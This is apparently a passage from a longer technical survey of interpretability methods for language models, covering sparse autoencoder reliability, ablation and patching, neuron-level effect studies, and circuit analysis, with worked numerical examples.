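|---|---|---|---|
| Average active features | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Found by TopK | 84.9% | 99.9% | 43% |
| Found by BatchTopK | 84.8% | 0.1% | 7–9% |
| Found by JumpReLU | 0% | almost none | 7–9% |

When some features were more frequent than others, all four designs that Korznikov and colleagues tested explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, and the directions these designs found belonged almost entirely to the most frequent features. TopK found several times as many features as the other designs, but explained variance did not reflect this difference.

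Differences in how crowded the feature directions were may explain why BatchTopK did well in one study and badly in the other. Korznikov and colleagues used 32 features per dimension, compared with 1.3 for Tang and colleagues. The compressed-sensing estimate of how many dimensions are needed, k log(m/k) without its constants, is about 102 for Korznikov and colleagues, who had 100 dimensions, and about 46 for Tang and colleagues, who had 768. The percentage of features found also depends on how close a match is required. Tang and colleagues counted a feature as found only if its cosine similarity with a learned direction exceeded 0.95, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

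Tang and colleagues improved recovery slightly by fixing some of the autoencoder's directions in advance. TopK then found 87.63% of the remaining features. For real images, they took the fixed directions from the average activations of labelled classes, which requires the labels that dictionary learning was meant to avoid.

### Changing only the random seed

Nobody knows the true features of a trained language model, but researchers can check whether two autoencoders learn the same features from it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They matched the units of the two runs as closely as possible and counted a pair as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder.

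The runs shared 30% of their features when autoencoders with about 131,000 units were trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B. They shared 42% on the much smaller Pythia 160M, where the autoencoders had about 33,000 units. After nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the units in a typical autoencoder still had no counterpart in any of the others. Longer training increased the overlap. TopK autoencoders agreed less than those trained with the penalty. Earlier studies that used the penalty and smaller dictionaries had found more than 90% agreement on GPT-2.

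Many of the units found in only one run still had clear descriptions. One responded to words typical of legal and formal language. Its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.91, although the closest unit in the other run was a poor match. A unit can therefore be easy to interpret even if another run would not find it.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give a partial answer to this problem in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 units, on GPT-2. On average, about 75% of the units in one run had a close match in another. Most units reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The 75% figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because they compared only the decoder directions and used a different model and layer.

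Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable units harmed the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even though they removed four unstable units for every stable one to compensate for how rarely the unstable ones were active. The descriptions of unstable units also mentioned fragments of words more often. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of them, compared with 11.3% for stable units.

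The individual unstable directions changed between runs, but together they covered much the same part of the activation space. We would expect this if several sets of directions describe the same region equally well, just as any two different directions in a plane can describe every point in it. However, the region is large, with an effective dimension of about 60% of the layer's width, so agreement on it determines far less than agreement on individual directions would.

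### Larger dictionaries

Adding units doesn't make the runs converge. In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their units across seeds.

Feature splitting is one reason to expect changes with dictionary size. A larger dictionary replaces one feature of a smaller dictionary with several more specific ones. Splitting can improve the reconstruction, and Chen and colleagues' theorem allows it as one of the ambiguities. We therefore cannot estimate how many features the network has by counting the active units in a large dictionary.

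Feature absorption is a more serious problem, as in the second river dictionary. Its first unit seems to detect rivers, but it is silent for the Nile because the specific unit has absorbed that case. An investigator who read a sample of texts that activate the first unit could reasonably label it "river" and never notice the gap. Tang and colleagues prove that whenever an autoencoder can represent a general concept through its subconcepts, it can also represent that concept with one subconcept moved to a unit of its own. The theorem establishes that absorption is possible but does not estimate how often it occurs. Paulo and Belrose found none in the autoencoders they tested for it, but they caution that the available test was not designed for the kind of layer they studied.

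### Directions close to a random start

Korznikov and colleagues tested how much an autoencoder's score depends on learning the right directions. They trained ordinary autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B, an open model, and others whose decoder directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.

| Test | Fully trained | Close to random start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
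| Accuracy of predictions from unit descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy when one unit serves as a probe | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing of facts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In the second test, a language model described what activates a unit, and a second model used the description to guess which of 100 texts would activate it. Random guessing scores 0.5 on the second and third tests.

The restriction still left the units room to learn a good deal. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have one of 0.6 to any chosen direction perpendicular to that starting point, and in a layer of 2,304 neurons, almost any feature is nearly perpendicular to a random start. A stricter version, which held the directions completely fixed, explained only 0.58 of the variance and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on editing, against 0.72 to 0.74 for full training. But its accuracy as a one-unit probe was 0.70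 with 225 active units, the same as the fully trained version. With tens of thousands of units to choose from, some will correlate with a given concept by chance. Single-unit probing is therefore very weak evidence of whether the directions are right, and reconstruction and editing are somewhat stronger evidence.

### Useful without being unique

Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not the method itself. Paulo and Belrose regard a dictionary as a practical way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of the features a model uses. An imperfect dictionary can still help detect a concept or change an output.

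In the editing test, the researchers encode the activations for a word such as "Paris", replace some of the unit values with those for "Tokyo", decode the result and let the model continue. A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that its people speak French. The score of 0.72 averages success at changing the chosen fact and at preserving the others. It shows that interventions through the dictionary can be fairly selective, but the restricted autoencoders did equally well, so it doesn't show that these units are the network's own. The method also learns from examples which units to replace, so the score doesn't depend on the dictionary alone.

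Sparse units can also be easier for people to understand. Klindt and colleagues cite a 2012 study of word vectors in which people tried to spot the word that didn't belong in a list. The participants' precision was 46.33% for lists drawn from ordinary compressed vectors and 92.33% for lists drawn from sparse ones.

Whether a recovered unit is useful depends on the purpose. If a unit helps an investigator find suspicious texts, it may not matter that another seed would have produced a different unit. Absorption matters more, because a monitor built on the river unit would miss every text about the Nile. Shi and colleagues therefore conclude that recovered features are useful for detection and intervention in particular settings.

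### Splitting the weights instead

An autoencoder describes the activations that a layer produces, but not how the network's weights compute them. Parameter decomposition splits the weights themselves into components. In a simple version, a weight matrix A becomes a sum

A = P1 + P2 + … + PC,

where each component is simple, for example a matrix of rank one, and only a few components matter on any one input. Removing the others for that input should leave the output almost unchanged. Because the components add up to the original weights, the result is a description of the network itself and not of a substitute trained to imitate it.

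Suppose a layer has the weights

A = [2 1; 1 2],

where the semicolon separates the rows. We can split it in two ways:

| Components | Inputs that need only one component |
|---|---|
| [1.5 1.5; 1.5 1.5] and [0.5 −0.5; −0.5 0.5] | multiples of (1, 1) or (1, −1) |
| [2 0; 1 0] and [0 1; 0 2] | multiples of (1, 0) or (0, 1) |

The input (1, 1) gives (3, 3). In the first split, the first component produces all of this and the second produces (0, 0). In the second split, both components contribute. For the input (1, 0), both components contribute in the first split, but only one does in the second.

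Both splits add up to A exactly, so the weights alone give no reason to prefer either. The investigator has to choose between them by looking at which inputs the layer receives. If it often receives inputs such as (3, 1), both splits need both of their components.

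## What do ablation and patching show about a unit's effect on outputs?

To measure how much a network's outputs depend on a unit, researchers change the unit while the network runs and compare the outputs with those from an unaltered run. Splitting a layer's activations or weights into parts doesn't show this dependence.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) recounts an example from Cammarata's essay on neurons. The language model Qwen3-32B answered a riddle based on *The Lion King* with "Scar". When Goodfire researchers removed a group of 18 "Lion King" neurons, the model answered "Simba" instead, and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left that probability at 0.91.

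The answer depends on this group of 18 neurons, but it's unclear whether four of them would have been enough or whether they carry any information about the film. The essay doesn't report how the researchers chose the size of the group or what they replaced the neurons' activations with.

### Four ways to replace an activation

Zero ablation replaces a unit's activation with 0. Mean ablation replaces it with the unit's average activation over a reference set of inputs, and resampling ablation replaces it with the unit's activation on some other input. Patching also copies an activation from another input, but the investigator chooses that input because it differs from the original in a particular way.

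In network A at the input (2, 1), the output is 4 minus the third neuron's activation, which is normally 2. Changing only that neuron gives:

| Intervention | New value | Output | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | 4 | What changes if the neuron contributes nothing? |
| Mean ablation over (1, 0), (1, 1), (2, 1) and (2, 2) | 1.5 | 2.5 | Does it matter how far the neuron is from its usual value? |
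| Resampling from (1, 1) | 1 | 3 | Does it matter that the value comes from this input? |
| Patching from (3, 2), where both inputs are larger by 1 | 4 | 0 | How does the chosen difference affect the output through this neuron? |

Zero ablation and mean ablation may set a unit to a value it never takes. For example, a neuron that is 0 on half of all inputs and 10 on the rest has an average of 5, so mean ablation gives the later layers a value they never normally receive. A resampled value is always one the neuron takes on some input, although it may not normally occur with the activations around it.

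For a language model, the investigator also has to choose what to measure. Yavuz uses the margin between two possible answers,

m = logit(c) − logit(w),

where c is the first token of the correct answer and w is the first token of a chosen alternative. The effect of intervening on a set S of neurons is the fall in the margin:

Δ(S) = m(clean) − m(S)

The margin is the natural log of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities, so a margin of 4 makes the correct token about 55 times as probable as the alternative. If an intervention changes the two logits from 10 and 6 to 7 and 9, the margin goes from 4 to −2 and the effect is 6. Dividing this effect by the clean margin gives 1.5. Any value above 1 means the alternative is now more probable than the correct token, which Yavuz calls a flip.

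The margin can fall because the correct answer's logit falls or because the alternative's logit rises. An investigator who claims that an intervention pushed the model towards "Simba" therefore has to check the two logits separately.

### When removing one unit changes nothing

Suppose an output is min(1, u1 + u2), and both units have the value 1. Setting either unit alone to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero reduces it to 0. An investigator who removed one unit at a time would conclude that neither unit affects the output.

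The opposite error occurs with ReLU(u1 + u2 − 1), which is also 1 when both units are 1. Removing either unit reduces this output to 0, and removing both does no further damage. The separate effects add up to 2, but the joint effect is only 1. Investigators measure such departures with the interaction

I(1, 2) = Δ({1, 2}) − Δ({1}) − Δ({2}),

which is 1 in the first example and −1 in the second.

Testing pairs isn't enough either. If the output is min(1, u1 + u2 + u3) and all three units are at 1, it changes only when the investigator removes all three. Similarly, with twelve units at 1, a network that returns min(1, u1 + … + u12) matches one that always returns 1 in 4,095 of the 4,096 possible experiments, counting the one that removes nothing. They differ only when the investigator removes all twelve. Without further assumptions, knowing the effect of every removal therefore requires testing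 every subset.

Each unit can be present or absent, so n units have 2ⁿ subsets. Twelve units have 4,096 subsets, the 18 Lion King neurons have 262,144, and 40 units have about 1.1 trillion. At a thousand experiments per second, testing every subset takes about four seconds for 12 units and about 35 years for 40. The investigator also has to decide which units to test. According to Hindustan Times, GPT-2 XL, an early language model, has 307,200 neurons, and there are about 10⁵⁷ ways to choose 12 of them.

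### Estimating effects from slopes

To choose candidates, researchers often estimate every neuron's effect from slopes. If a neuron has the activation a and the investigator would replace it with a′, the estimated effect is

(a − a′) · ∂m/∂a,

where ∂m/∂a is the slope of the margin with respect to the activation. For zero ablation, a′ is 0. One backward pass, the computation that training uses to find gradients, gives the slopes for all neurons at once, so nobody has to run a separate experiment for each.

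The estimate treats the margin as a straight line between a and a′. If the margin is smooth and its second derivative never exceeds M in absolute value between those points, the error is at most ½M(a − a′)². Doubling the change quadruples this bound.

Estimating the effect of ablation from the slope can give a value that is much too low or much too high. If the margin is min(1, u) and u is 3, the slope is 0, so the estimated effect of zero ablation is 0, but the true effect is 1. If the margin is ReLU(u − 2) and u is 3, the slope is 1, so the estimate is 3, but the true effect is still 1. Adding up estimates for several neurons also ignores their interactions.

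An exploratory post, *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, ranked the neurons of Gemma 2 2B by the product of gradient and difference in activation, using pairs of minimally different prompts. A small set of neurons had a disproportionate influence on the next token, though the effects levelled off because of nonlinearity and normalisation. A commenter objected that sorting by gradient would turn up a small, powerful set even if the neurons were random. The author replied that multiplying by the difference in activation seems to filter out neurons that are influential everywhere but barely change with the context. This improves on ranking by gradient alone, since a neuron with the same activation on both prompts scores zero. It doesn't fully answer the objection, because the strongest few of many random neurons would still stand out.

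### Self-repair

In min(1, u1 + u2), both units were already active, but a unit can also become active only when another is removed. Suppose u2 = ReLU(1 − u1) and the output is u1 + u2. If u1 is 1 in normal runs, then u2 is 0 and the output is 1. Setting u1 to 0 raises u2 to 1, so the output doesn't change, even though u2 would be inactive in recordings of normal runs.

Removing u1 while holding u2 at its original value of 0 reduces the output from 1 to 0, so u1's direct effect is 1. Its total effect is 0 because u2 compensates when it is free to change. The total effect shows whether removing a unit will change the model's behaviour, while the direct effect helps explain how the undisturbed model produced its answer.

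Yavuz cites two early findings of this kind in language models. In 2022, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small has backup attention heads, which take over when researchers ablate the primary ones. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues described the Hydra effect, in which later layers compensate for an ablated layer.

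Normalisation can weakly compensate for a removed unit, even without a backup unit. Suppose two units each add (3, 0) to the last hidden vector and the rest of the network adds (0, 8), for a total of (6, 8). If the normalisation rescales this to length 1, the first coordinate becomes 0.6. Removing one of the units leaves (3, 8), whose first coordinate after rescaling is about 0.35. Dividing by the original length of 10 would have given 0.3.

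A recent ablation study by Tigges and colleagues measured how much of a model can be removed at once. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which runs only a few of its many blocks of neurons on each token. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those blocks raised the model's average prediction loss by only 2.9%. The ablated neurons change from token to token, so the result doesn't mean that 92.2% of the model's neurons are unnecessary.

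inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model had to keep on each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as size increased. However, the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest.

Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these neurons generally represent related concepts. All these experiments measure total effects, so they don't distinguish neurons that contribute nothing from neurons whose loss the model compensates for.

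### A group with a constant signal

In a November 2026 preprint, Yavuz tests every subset of 12 selected neurons. He replaces activations only at the last token of the prompt.

In the first study, the small model Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities by choosing between two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". Yavuz chose the neurons from two layers by their effect under zero ablation. For each question, he took the six with the strongest measured effects and the next six by estimated effect.

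Zero-ablating all 12 selected neurons lowered the margin by 27%, while ablating 12 random neurons from the same layers barely changed it. The selected neurons' individual effects added up almost perfectly, and no pair interacted detectably. The group's effect also carried over to rephrased questions. On ten new questions, ablating the same neurons lowered the margin by 24%.

When Yavuz gave these neurons the values they take on other capital questions, the margin changed by about 1% or less, whether or not the correct letter was the same in both questions. Mean ablation had almost no effect either. These results suggest that the neurons don't help represent the answer.

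The neurons' activations were nearly the same on every question, typically differing from their average by 0.12, compared with a typical size of 2.53. Zero ablation therefore removed an almost constant signal that the model depends on, and Yavuz found no evidence that this signal contained anything specific to Paris.

A unit with a constant value can affect the output without favouring either answer. Suppose logit(A) − logit(B) = u·s, where u is always 2.5 and s is 1 if option A is correct and −1 if option B is. The margin for the correct answer is then always 2.5. Zeroing u removes the whole margin, but replacing u with its value from another question changes nothing, because only s depends on which option is correct. Something similar may have happened in Qwen3-0.6B. The same neuron had the strongest effect on all ten questions and still did when Yavuz swapped the two options, so a fixed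 preference for one letter can't explain its effect.

### From Scar to Simba

For the second study, Yavuz wrote 20 questions that require two steps. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", for example, a model has to get from the film to Simba, called the bridge, and from Simba to Scar. Three models with between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters could answer nearly all the separate steps but only about half of the combined questions. When they failed, they typically answered with the bridge. Yavuz kept the questions that each model answered correctly with a margin of at least 1.

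He then asked the model only the first question, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", recorded the activations and patched 12 of them into the run on the combined question. He selected a separate group of 12 for each question.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Patching makes the bridge preferred | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Written answer starts with the bridge | 9 | 9 | 8 |
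| Patching random neurons makes the bridge preferred | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Effect divided by clean margin | 1.52 | 1.89 | 1.82 |
| The same, with values from another combined question | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Median size of the smallest flipping subset | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Flipped questions with disjoint flipping subsets | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

With patching, Qwen3-1.7B answered "France" instead of "Paris" when Yavuz asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Some answers were less clear. When he asked which country contains the city where the Beatles formed, the model replied "Liverpool, England", which counts as starting with the bridge (the intermediate answer, Liverpool) even though it includes the correct answer.

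Patching typically raised the bridge's logit by 4.1 and lowered the correct answer's by 3.7. Zero-ablating groups selected for that purpose lowered the correct answer's logit by 5.4 but raised the bridge's by only 2.7. In Qwen3-1.7B, zero ablation raised the bridge's logit by only 0.5, so when removing neurons shifts the answer from "Scar" to "Simba", the shift can come mainly from a drop in the logit for "Scar".

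Part of the patching effect also came from disruption, since values from an unrelated combined question lowered the margin by about half as much as the matching values did. The estimates are imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 1.40 for Qwen3-1.7B. Yavuz doesn't claim that the neurons carry only the bridge.

These groups were much more specific than the group in the first study. Yavuz applied each group to other combined questions, using values from those questions' own first steps. The effect was only 0.18, 0.09 and 0.11 of the clean margin in the three models. On rephrasings of the original question, the subsets kept almost the same order of strength.

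### A few neurons often suffice

Changing a model's answer rarely required all 12 neurons in a group. For the Lion King question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, eight in Llama 3.2 1B and seven in Gemma 3 1B. In eight cases across the three models, a single neuron was enough.

In Yavuz's experiments, effects accumulated gradually, with no sudden jump when a particular combination was complete. Subsets had about 20% less effect on average than the sum of their neurons' separate effects, and only 22 of 2,112 pairs had interactions above the threshold. However, his method for choosing neurons makes this result more likely because, as he acknowledges, it favours neurons that matter individually. For example, if an output is min(1, u1 + u2) and both units are at 1, removing either one alone changes nothing and each has a slope of 0, so a search based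 on single effects and slopes would select neither.

If patching either of two disjoint subsets of neurons (subsets that share no neuron) is enough to change the answer, the original answer depended on both. The subsets are therefore not backups for each other, because when two units are backups, the output depends on neither alone. For example, u1 and u2 are backups in min(1, u1 + u2).

Two disjoint subsets of a group can each flip an answer simply because the margin is small. Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1. If the clean margin is 4, any five neurons flip the answer, and the group has room for two disjoint sets of five. If the clean margin is 7, flipping the answer takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight must overlap. Yavuz's results follow this pattern. Among the questions whose answers the full group flipped, disjoint subsets existed for 13 of 15 with margins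 below 4, but only 4 of 13 with larger margins. He chose the cut-off after looking at some of the data, so the pattern needs a new test. He also identified the disjoint subsets from margins alone, without checking what the model would write.

The study has one author, uses small models and includes at most 11 combined questions per model. Yavuz drew only one random group of neurons per question, and rounding in the second study could change an effect by up to half a logit. He didn't test Goodfire's 18 neurons because Qwen3-32B didn't fit in his available memory, so his results don't refute that demonstration. The first study shows that a group can have a large effect, pass a comparison with random neurons and transfer to new questions without carrying the concept in question.

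### Controls for content

Intervening on random neurons tests whether any similar disturbance would have the same effect. To test what information a unit carries, the investigator has to change the input that the replacement value comes from.

| Replacement | A unit that is needed but nearly constant | A unit that carries the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | The margin falls | The margin usually falls |
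| Value from another input with the same concept | Almost no change | Little change |
| Value from an input with a different concept | Almost no change | The output moves towards the new concept |

The third row separates the two only if the source input has a different concept. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the token "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Swapping the neuron's values between a prompt about the tool and a prompt about the author might change nothing, even though the neuron helps produce "John" in both.

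The new output should also be the one we would expect from the concept. If some neurons represent the country in the Eiffel Tower question, replacing France with Spain in those neurons should make the model answer "Madrid". A fall in the probability of "Paris" isn't enough, since disruption can cause that too. The exchange of Spanish and French in Claude Sonnet 4.5 met this stricter standard, because the model then named the franc.

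Researchers can also test a written description of a unit by intervention. Tigges and colleagues had a model simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token from its description. The simulated values undid 73% of the ablation damage that the test could restore. This is better evidence for the description than ablation alone, because the result also depends on when the neuron is active and how strongly.

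A lack of effect is harder to interpret, because another unit may carry the same concept or a later unit may compensate. The investigator also has to patch groups of units and measure direct effects before concluding that a unit doesn't affect the output.

An informative test of the 18 Lion King neurons would be to replace their values with the ones they take on a similar riddle about another film. If the model still answered "Scar", the neurons would probably be supplying something needed to answer both riddles.

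## How does circuit analysis trace the path from units to outputs?

Ablating or patching a unit shows whether an output depends on it, but not which other units carry its effect to the output. Researchers use circuit analysis to look for that route. A circuit is a subset of a network's units and connections that they say carries out one behaviour, such as choosing the right name to finish a sentence.

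### Adding up direct effects

The simplest path runs directly from a unit to the logits. Each layer of a transformer adds the outputs of its attention heads and of a block of neurons to the residual stream, whose final value is the last hidden vector. Zhang and colleagues point out that this lets us split the final prediction into contributions from individual parts. Each logit is a weighted sum of the last hidden vector's entries, so it can also be written as a sum with one term per part, where each term is that part's direct effect.

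Suppose a model has to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". Its last hidden vector has three coordinates. The first is the logit for "Mary", the second is the logit for "John", and the third affects neither logit.

| Part | Adds to the sum | Effect on "Mary" | Effect on "John" | Effect on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input embedding | (1, 2, 0) | 1 | 2 | −1 |
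| Early head | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Late head | (3, 0, 0) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Neurons | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | (5, 2, 1) | 5 | 2 | 3 |

Measured by direct effects, the late head contributes the most and the early head contributes nothing. But suppose the late head computes its output by multiplying the third coordinate, which the early head writes, by 3. If we remove the early head, the late head outputs zero, both logits are 2, and the margin disappears, so the early head's total effect is 3. Direct effects therefore identify the parts that write the answer but miss the earlier parts that determine what gets written.

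In real models, the final normalisation also rescales the sum, but the split still works for a given input if we hold the scaling factor at its value on that input.

### Finding and testing a circuit

Researchers include the indirect routes by treating the model as a graph. The nodes are the model's parts, and an edge connects two nodes if the later one takes the earlier one's output as input. Intervening on an edge changes what the later part receives from the earlier one, but not what other parts receive from it. In the example, we could remove the early head's contribution from only the late head's input.

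The search usually starts with pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. In the example, changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer. The researcher chooses a metric, usually the margin between the two answers, and scores each edge by how much the metric changes when the edge's value is replaced with its value from the other prompt. The researcher then keeps the edges with the highest scores and replaces the values of the rest in the same way.

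The standard test compares the margin m(C) of the remaining circuit with the full model's margin m(M) and the margin m(∅) when every part takes its value from the other prompt:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Suppose the margin is 3 for the full model, −3 with everything replaced, and 2.4 with only the circuit kept. The circuit then recovers 5.4 of the 6-point difference, so its faithfulness is 0.9. The reverse experiment replaces the circuit and keeps the rest. If the margin is then −1.8, the rest of the model recovers 1.2 of the 6 points, or 0.2. Researchers call this second number completeness. Its ideal value is 0, so a value of 0.2 means the circuit is missing something.

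The best-known circuit completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, explained how GPT-2 Small does this using 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) describes two of the classes, the name-mover heads that produce the right name and the S-inhibition heads that suppress the wrong one. Wang and colleagues tested the circuit for faithfulness, completeness and minimality (having no unnecessary parts). They concluded that the tests supported their explanation but also revealed gaps in it.

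They found the circuit by hand, using several methods. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm that removes edges one at a time. The algorithm works with very coarse units, such as entire attention heads, as Gao, Rajaram and colleagues note in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). It also has to run the model again for each edge it tests, which becomes impractical in large models.

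Researchers therefore often estimate the effects of edges from slopes, as they do for neurons. Integrated gradients reduces the error in these estimates by averaging the slope over points between the two values. For the margin min(1, u) with u at 3, the slope is 0, so the slope alone gives an estimated effect of 0. The average slope from 0 to 3 is 1/3, and multiplying it by the change of 3 gives the true effect of 1. Averaging over only five points (0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3) gives an estimate of 0.6, because the slope is 1 at the first point and 0 at the others.

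### Attribution graphs

Whole attention heads and blocks of neurons are too coarse to show which concepts a model uses. Attribution graphs, which Anthropic's researchers introduced in 2025, trace effects between sparse features instead. They rely on transcoders, which are built like sparse autoencoders but learn to approximate a block's output from its input. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature that reads from one layer can write to several later ones.

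To build the graph for a prompt, the researchers run the original model and replace its neurons with the active transcoder features. They add the difference between the true and approximate outputs as an error term, so the replacement gives the same result as the original on this prompt. They also hold fixed the attention patterns, which determine how much each head copies from each position, and the scaling factors used in normalisation. This makes the input to each feature a sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the errors.

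For example, suppose an earlier feature has the value 2 and writes a direction that a later feature reads with strength 0.5. The earlier feature then contributes 2 × 0.5 = 1 through the residual stream. It may also contribute through an attention head. If the head gives the earlier feature's position a weight of 0.4, and the later feature reads the direction, as transformed by the head, with strength 1.5, this route adds 2 × 0.4 × 1.5 = 1.2. If the later feature's total input is 3 and error terms supply 0.5 of it, features don't explain a sixth of the input.

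The researchers then remove the features and edges that contribute little to the output, group the remaining features by meaning, and test the resulting explanation by changing those features in the original model. They need this test because the graph's effects are exact only while the attention patterns and the set of active features stay the same.

Even a pruned graph can be hard to read. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) note in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* that the graphs can have hundreds of densely connected nodes, which people have to group by hand. According to Gao and colleagues, the connections between features are also noisy when calculated for the whole model, so researchers have to trace each prompt separately.

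Fixing the attention patterns also means the graph can't explain why heads attend where they do. For the sentence about Mary and John, a graph could show that a head copied "Mary" to the end of the sentence, but not why the head attended to "Mary" instead of "John". A later method traces the causes of attention as well. Gao and colleagues call this progress but say it usually doesn't yield simple circuits, because many heads each do part of the computation.

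### Tracing individual neurons

Circuits traced through the model's own neurons have no error terms. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested whether these circuits can be as small as circuits of sparse features. They used Llama 3.1 8B and a subject-verb agreement task, with examples such as "The parents are" and "The parent is". In harder examples, another noun comes between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars have".

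They scored the neurons by computing slopes while holding fixed the attention patterns, the scaling factors and part of each neuron's nonlinear function. This needs one backward pass, compared with the ten they used for integrated gradients. They then tested the selected neurons in the unmodified model, on sentence pairs they had not used for scoring.

About 200 neurons, counted separately at each position in the text, were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. This was about as small as the circuits built from sparse autoencoder features for the same blocks. Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse because they used the coordinates of a block's output instead of the activations of the neurons inside the block. In one comparison, this choice made the circuits about 100 times larger. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to align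 with neurons, while nothing similar encourages them to align with the output coordinates.

The test ablates only neurons and leaves the attention heads running, so the 200 neurons are not a complete route from input to output. Their connections are also much harder to reduce than the neurons themselves. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness above 80%, which is far too many for a person to follow.

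### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also repeated one of Anthropic's best-known examples. A model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas could first identify the state as Texas and then recall that its capital is Austin, or it could have memorised a direct link from Dallas to Austin. Anthropic's graph, built from transcoder features, had shown the two-step route in a different model.

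In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, 257 neurons passed the threshold of 0.5% of the sum of the five highest logits. The researchers picked out 23 whose automatically written descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted them into six groups that matched Anthropic's categories: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

They then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Scaling any group except "state" could change the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states, as we would expect if the group represents the intermediate step. On most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

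The interventions are good evidence that the model uses the intermediate step. They are weaker evidence for the full diagram, because the researchers already had Anthropic's categories to compare with and chose the factor for each group separately. They also left 234 of the 257 neurons that passed the threshold, about 91%, out of the six groups.

### Networks with very few connections

Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, tried to avoid crowded circuits by training networks with few connections. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of nodes that could still do the task with every other node held at its average value.

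The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary dense models with the same overall prediction loss. Removing only a circuit's nodes badly damaged performance, so the rest of the network couldn't do the task without them.

One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another neuron's value is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it makes the matching mark more likely. These neurons and attention channels have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so the researchers are hopeful that they could have understood the circuit without task-specific data.

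A circuit for closing nested lists was used to predict how the model would handle new inputs. The model has to write one closing bracket after a flat list and two after a nested one. The circuit averages a signal for open brackets over the whole text and checks whether the average passes a threshold. Suppose the signal is 1 for each open bracket and the threshold is 0.2. A nested list with two open brackets in 8 tokens averages 0.25, and a flat list with one open bracket in 8 tokens averages 0.125, so the threshold tells them apart. But a nested list of 40 tokens averages only 0.05, so the circuit should treat it as flat. An unmatched open bracket in an earlier comment should raise the average and make the circuit treat a flat list as nested.

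Both kinds of input caused errors in the full model, and lengthening lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. These results are stronger evidence than a high faithfulness score because the researchers used their account of the mechanism to predict errors on inputs unlike those they had used to find it.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of whole circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained one at a time, which isn't true of dense models. However, the same weight can contribute to several circuits in different ways.

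The main disadvantage of sparse models is that they take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match the most capable models. They interpreted three circuits by hand, choosing ones that seemed simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

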